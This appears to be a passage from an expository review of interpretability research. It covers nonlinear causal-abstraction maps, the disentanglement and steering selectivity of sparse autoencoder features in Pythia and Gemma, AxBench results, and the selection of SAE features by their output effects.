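A natural next step is to let the search use curved maps as well as rotations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. One team entered two extensions of DAS in the part of the competition on variables like these. One extension passed the features through a small neural network during training, and the other only through a tanh function, which squashes large values.

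Both versions did clearly better than DAS on Llama-3.1-8B's city attributes. The simpler version averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. Gains on multiple-choice questions were small, mostly between zero and four percentage points. The simpler version did no better than DAS on the carry.

The more flexible version scored almost the same on cities as the simpler one, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. Its extra network is also used only during training, so it may have helped the search find a better subspace without the attributes being nonlinear.

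A more powerful map could succeed without revealing anything about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output results from some activation.

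Such a map is too powerful because every input has its own activation, which lets the map act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the value the algorithm's variable should have, and stores that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map selects an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map itself has then carried out the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing.

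In practice, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John even when the language models had random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map needed is therefore better evidence about the model than the existence of a map that works.

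A successful nonlinear swap alone proves little more than that the activation contains enough information to identify the attribute. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the map. Nobody has yet shown that nonlinear maps are necessary for large language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. The circles for days of the week don't count, because each lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. The clearest nonlinear cases come from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

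### Four concepts in one sentence

City attributes come from real facts, so researchers cannot choose how strongly they depend on each other. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences in which they could. Each sentence has four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

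For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

The researchers trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences from 0 to 1 but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test, so a method that had learned to treat the two as one concept would do badly.

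Probes identified the concepts best, as measured by MCC, until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached 0.9, when their scores fell sharply. Among the unsupervised methods, Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between sentences, were usually best. The shift autoencoders' scores stayed stable even at a correlation of 1, although their theoretical guarantee requires the two concepts to sometimes change separately. Public SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the artificial sentences.

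The SAEs scored high on disentanglement because most features represented one concept, but low on completeness because each concept was spread over several features. To count the features per concept, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAEs, accuracy levelled off at about ten features. For ReLU SAEs, it was still rising at 50, but these SAEs were barely sparse, with more than 40% of their features active at a time, so this result may not apply to better-tuned ones.

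Given these scores, we would expect steering to change one concept without changing others. If a feature represents only one concept, changing that feature should affect only that concept, though the effect may be weak because other features represent the concept too.

### Steering one concept at a time

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its maximum. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the chosen feature changed. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in log-odds for all eleven values of the four concepts.

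Write Δᵢⱼ for the change in value j when they steer the feature for value i. The selectivity of the feature is

|Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

where the sum covers only the values of the other three concepts. Suppose steering positive sentiment raises its log-odds by 2 and shifts each of the eight values for voice, tense and domain by 0.5. Selectivity is then 2/4 = 0.5. The score has no upper limit, and a feature without side effects would have infinite selectivity.

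Independence uses the same effects, but divides a value's response to its own feature by the sum of its responses to the features for other concepts. The table gives the average for each score, with the best individual result in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
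| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

For a sentiment feature, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect on each of the eight other values is 43% as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, the best average in the table, the side effect is 15% as large. Steering usually raised the log-odds of its target, and a few features were fairly selective, but most also shifted unrelated concepts.

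Correlated training data do not seem to be the main cause. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of Top-K features on Pythia from 0.84 to 0.53 but raised it on Gemma from 0.45 to 0.67. The generated text did occasionally show signs of mixing, though. After the prompt "Once upon a time", steering Gemma's science feature produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder, and the girl was also "brave" when science and positive sentiment had been fully correlated in training.

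Steering at five times the maximum is strong, and a probe may be unreliable on activations unlike its training data, so some of the side effects may be smaller with weaker steering. The sentences are also much simpler than natural text, but this makes the result more surprising, because four clearly distinct concepts in short sentences should be an easy case.

### Why joint effects still add up

Mueller and colleagues next steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, in both models and at both levels of correlation. The features did not interact, even though most of them were unselective.

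The mixed code for position and colour behaves the same way. Position is h₁ − h₂ and colour is 2h₂ − h₁, which gives the following effects.

| Edit | Change in position | Change in colour |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to h₁ | +1 | −1 |
| Add 1 to h₂ | −1 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | +1 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, yet each edit changes both factors. Effects add in this way whenever outputs depend linearly on edits. Edits are selective only if each one affects a single output. Showing that two features do not interact, or that they occupy separate subspaces, therefore does not show that either controls a single concept.

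Additivity follows almost automatically for the shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the linear probes that measure the effects also operate. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, because their edits pass through several nonlinear layers before reaching the probes.

Additivity could still be useful, because a researcher who knows the side effects of each feature might be able to combine features so that these effects cancel, as adding (2, 1) does in the mixed code. The experiment did not test this, and doing so would require measuring the effects on every concept that matters.

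### Detecting a concept and writing about it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method had to identify texts that contained a concept. Some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that relied on vocabulary.

In the steering test, the researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction while steering it towards the concept. A language model then gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero, so a response cannot score well by repeating one word.

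The table shows averages over two layers in each model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, trains one direction to do both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
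| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and one of the worst for steering. This is expected if the vector used to read a concept differs from the vector used to change it, as in the mixed code. The difference of means, which is closer to the vector used to change a concept, detected concepts as well as the probe and steered more than twice as effectively.

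Choosing SAE features with labels almost closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. Wrong descriptions therefore explain much of the SAEs' poor detection, but they do not fully explain the poor steering, because features that detected the concept well still failed to control it.

AxBench measures whether steering harms fluency or instruction following, but not whether steering towards one concept also introduces others. A high score is therefore evidence that a method can control a concept, but not that it can do so without changing other concepts.

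### Choosing features by their effects

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the features best at detecting a concept are usually not the ones that control it. The paper first multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. Of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, the share that are also among these 20 is the feature's input score.

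For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

(1 − r/V) · p,

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. Subtracting the value without steering gives the output score. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model very likely to produce one of the expected words, and the calculation needs no labelled examples.

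One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and stronger steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

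Among 100 random features from each layer of both models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. But steering with features from late layers can still fail. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features already screened for some effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36 failed to reach their steering target even at the strongest setting.

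Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with high enough output scores. The table compares their results with those Wu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
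| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the filter, SAE steering came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, though it still scored about half as high as prompting. The filter accounted for most of the gain at layer 20. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before filtering, so about three quarters of the gain there came from other differences in the set-up.

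The comparison may also favour the filtered SAEs. Each concept in AxBench comes from one SAE feature, so discarding a feature seems to discard its concept. The filtered average would then cover only concepts that SAEs can steer, while the other methods' averages cover all 500.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also found that better feature selection helps. They matched SAE features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. This result again measures how well SAEs do on the concepts that suit them, so it is more useful to someone looking for a few reliable controls than to someone who needs to control a particular concept.

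Changing a single feature may also not be enough when a concept is spread over about ten. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best set for steering. Features whose directions are close to a probe's direction often steer about as well, so adding them may recover parts of a concept that the SAE has split.

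None of these selection methods checks for side effects on other concepts, but Mueller and colleagues checked for them in their four-concept study. They repeated the steering experiment with the features that had the largest estimated effect on each concept at the final layer, instead of those that detected it best. The intended effects became much larger, but steering one concept still changed others, and selectivity was generally slightly lower than before.
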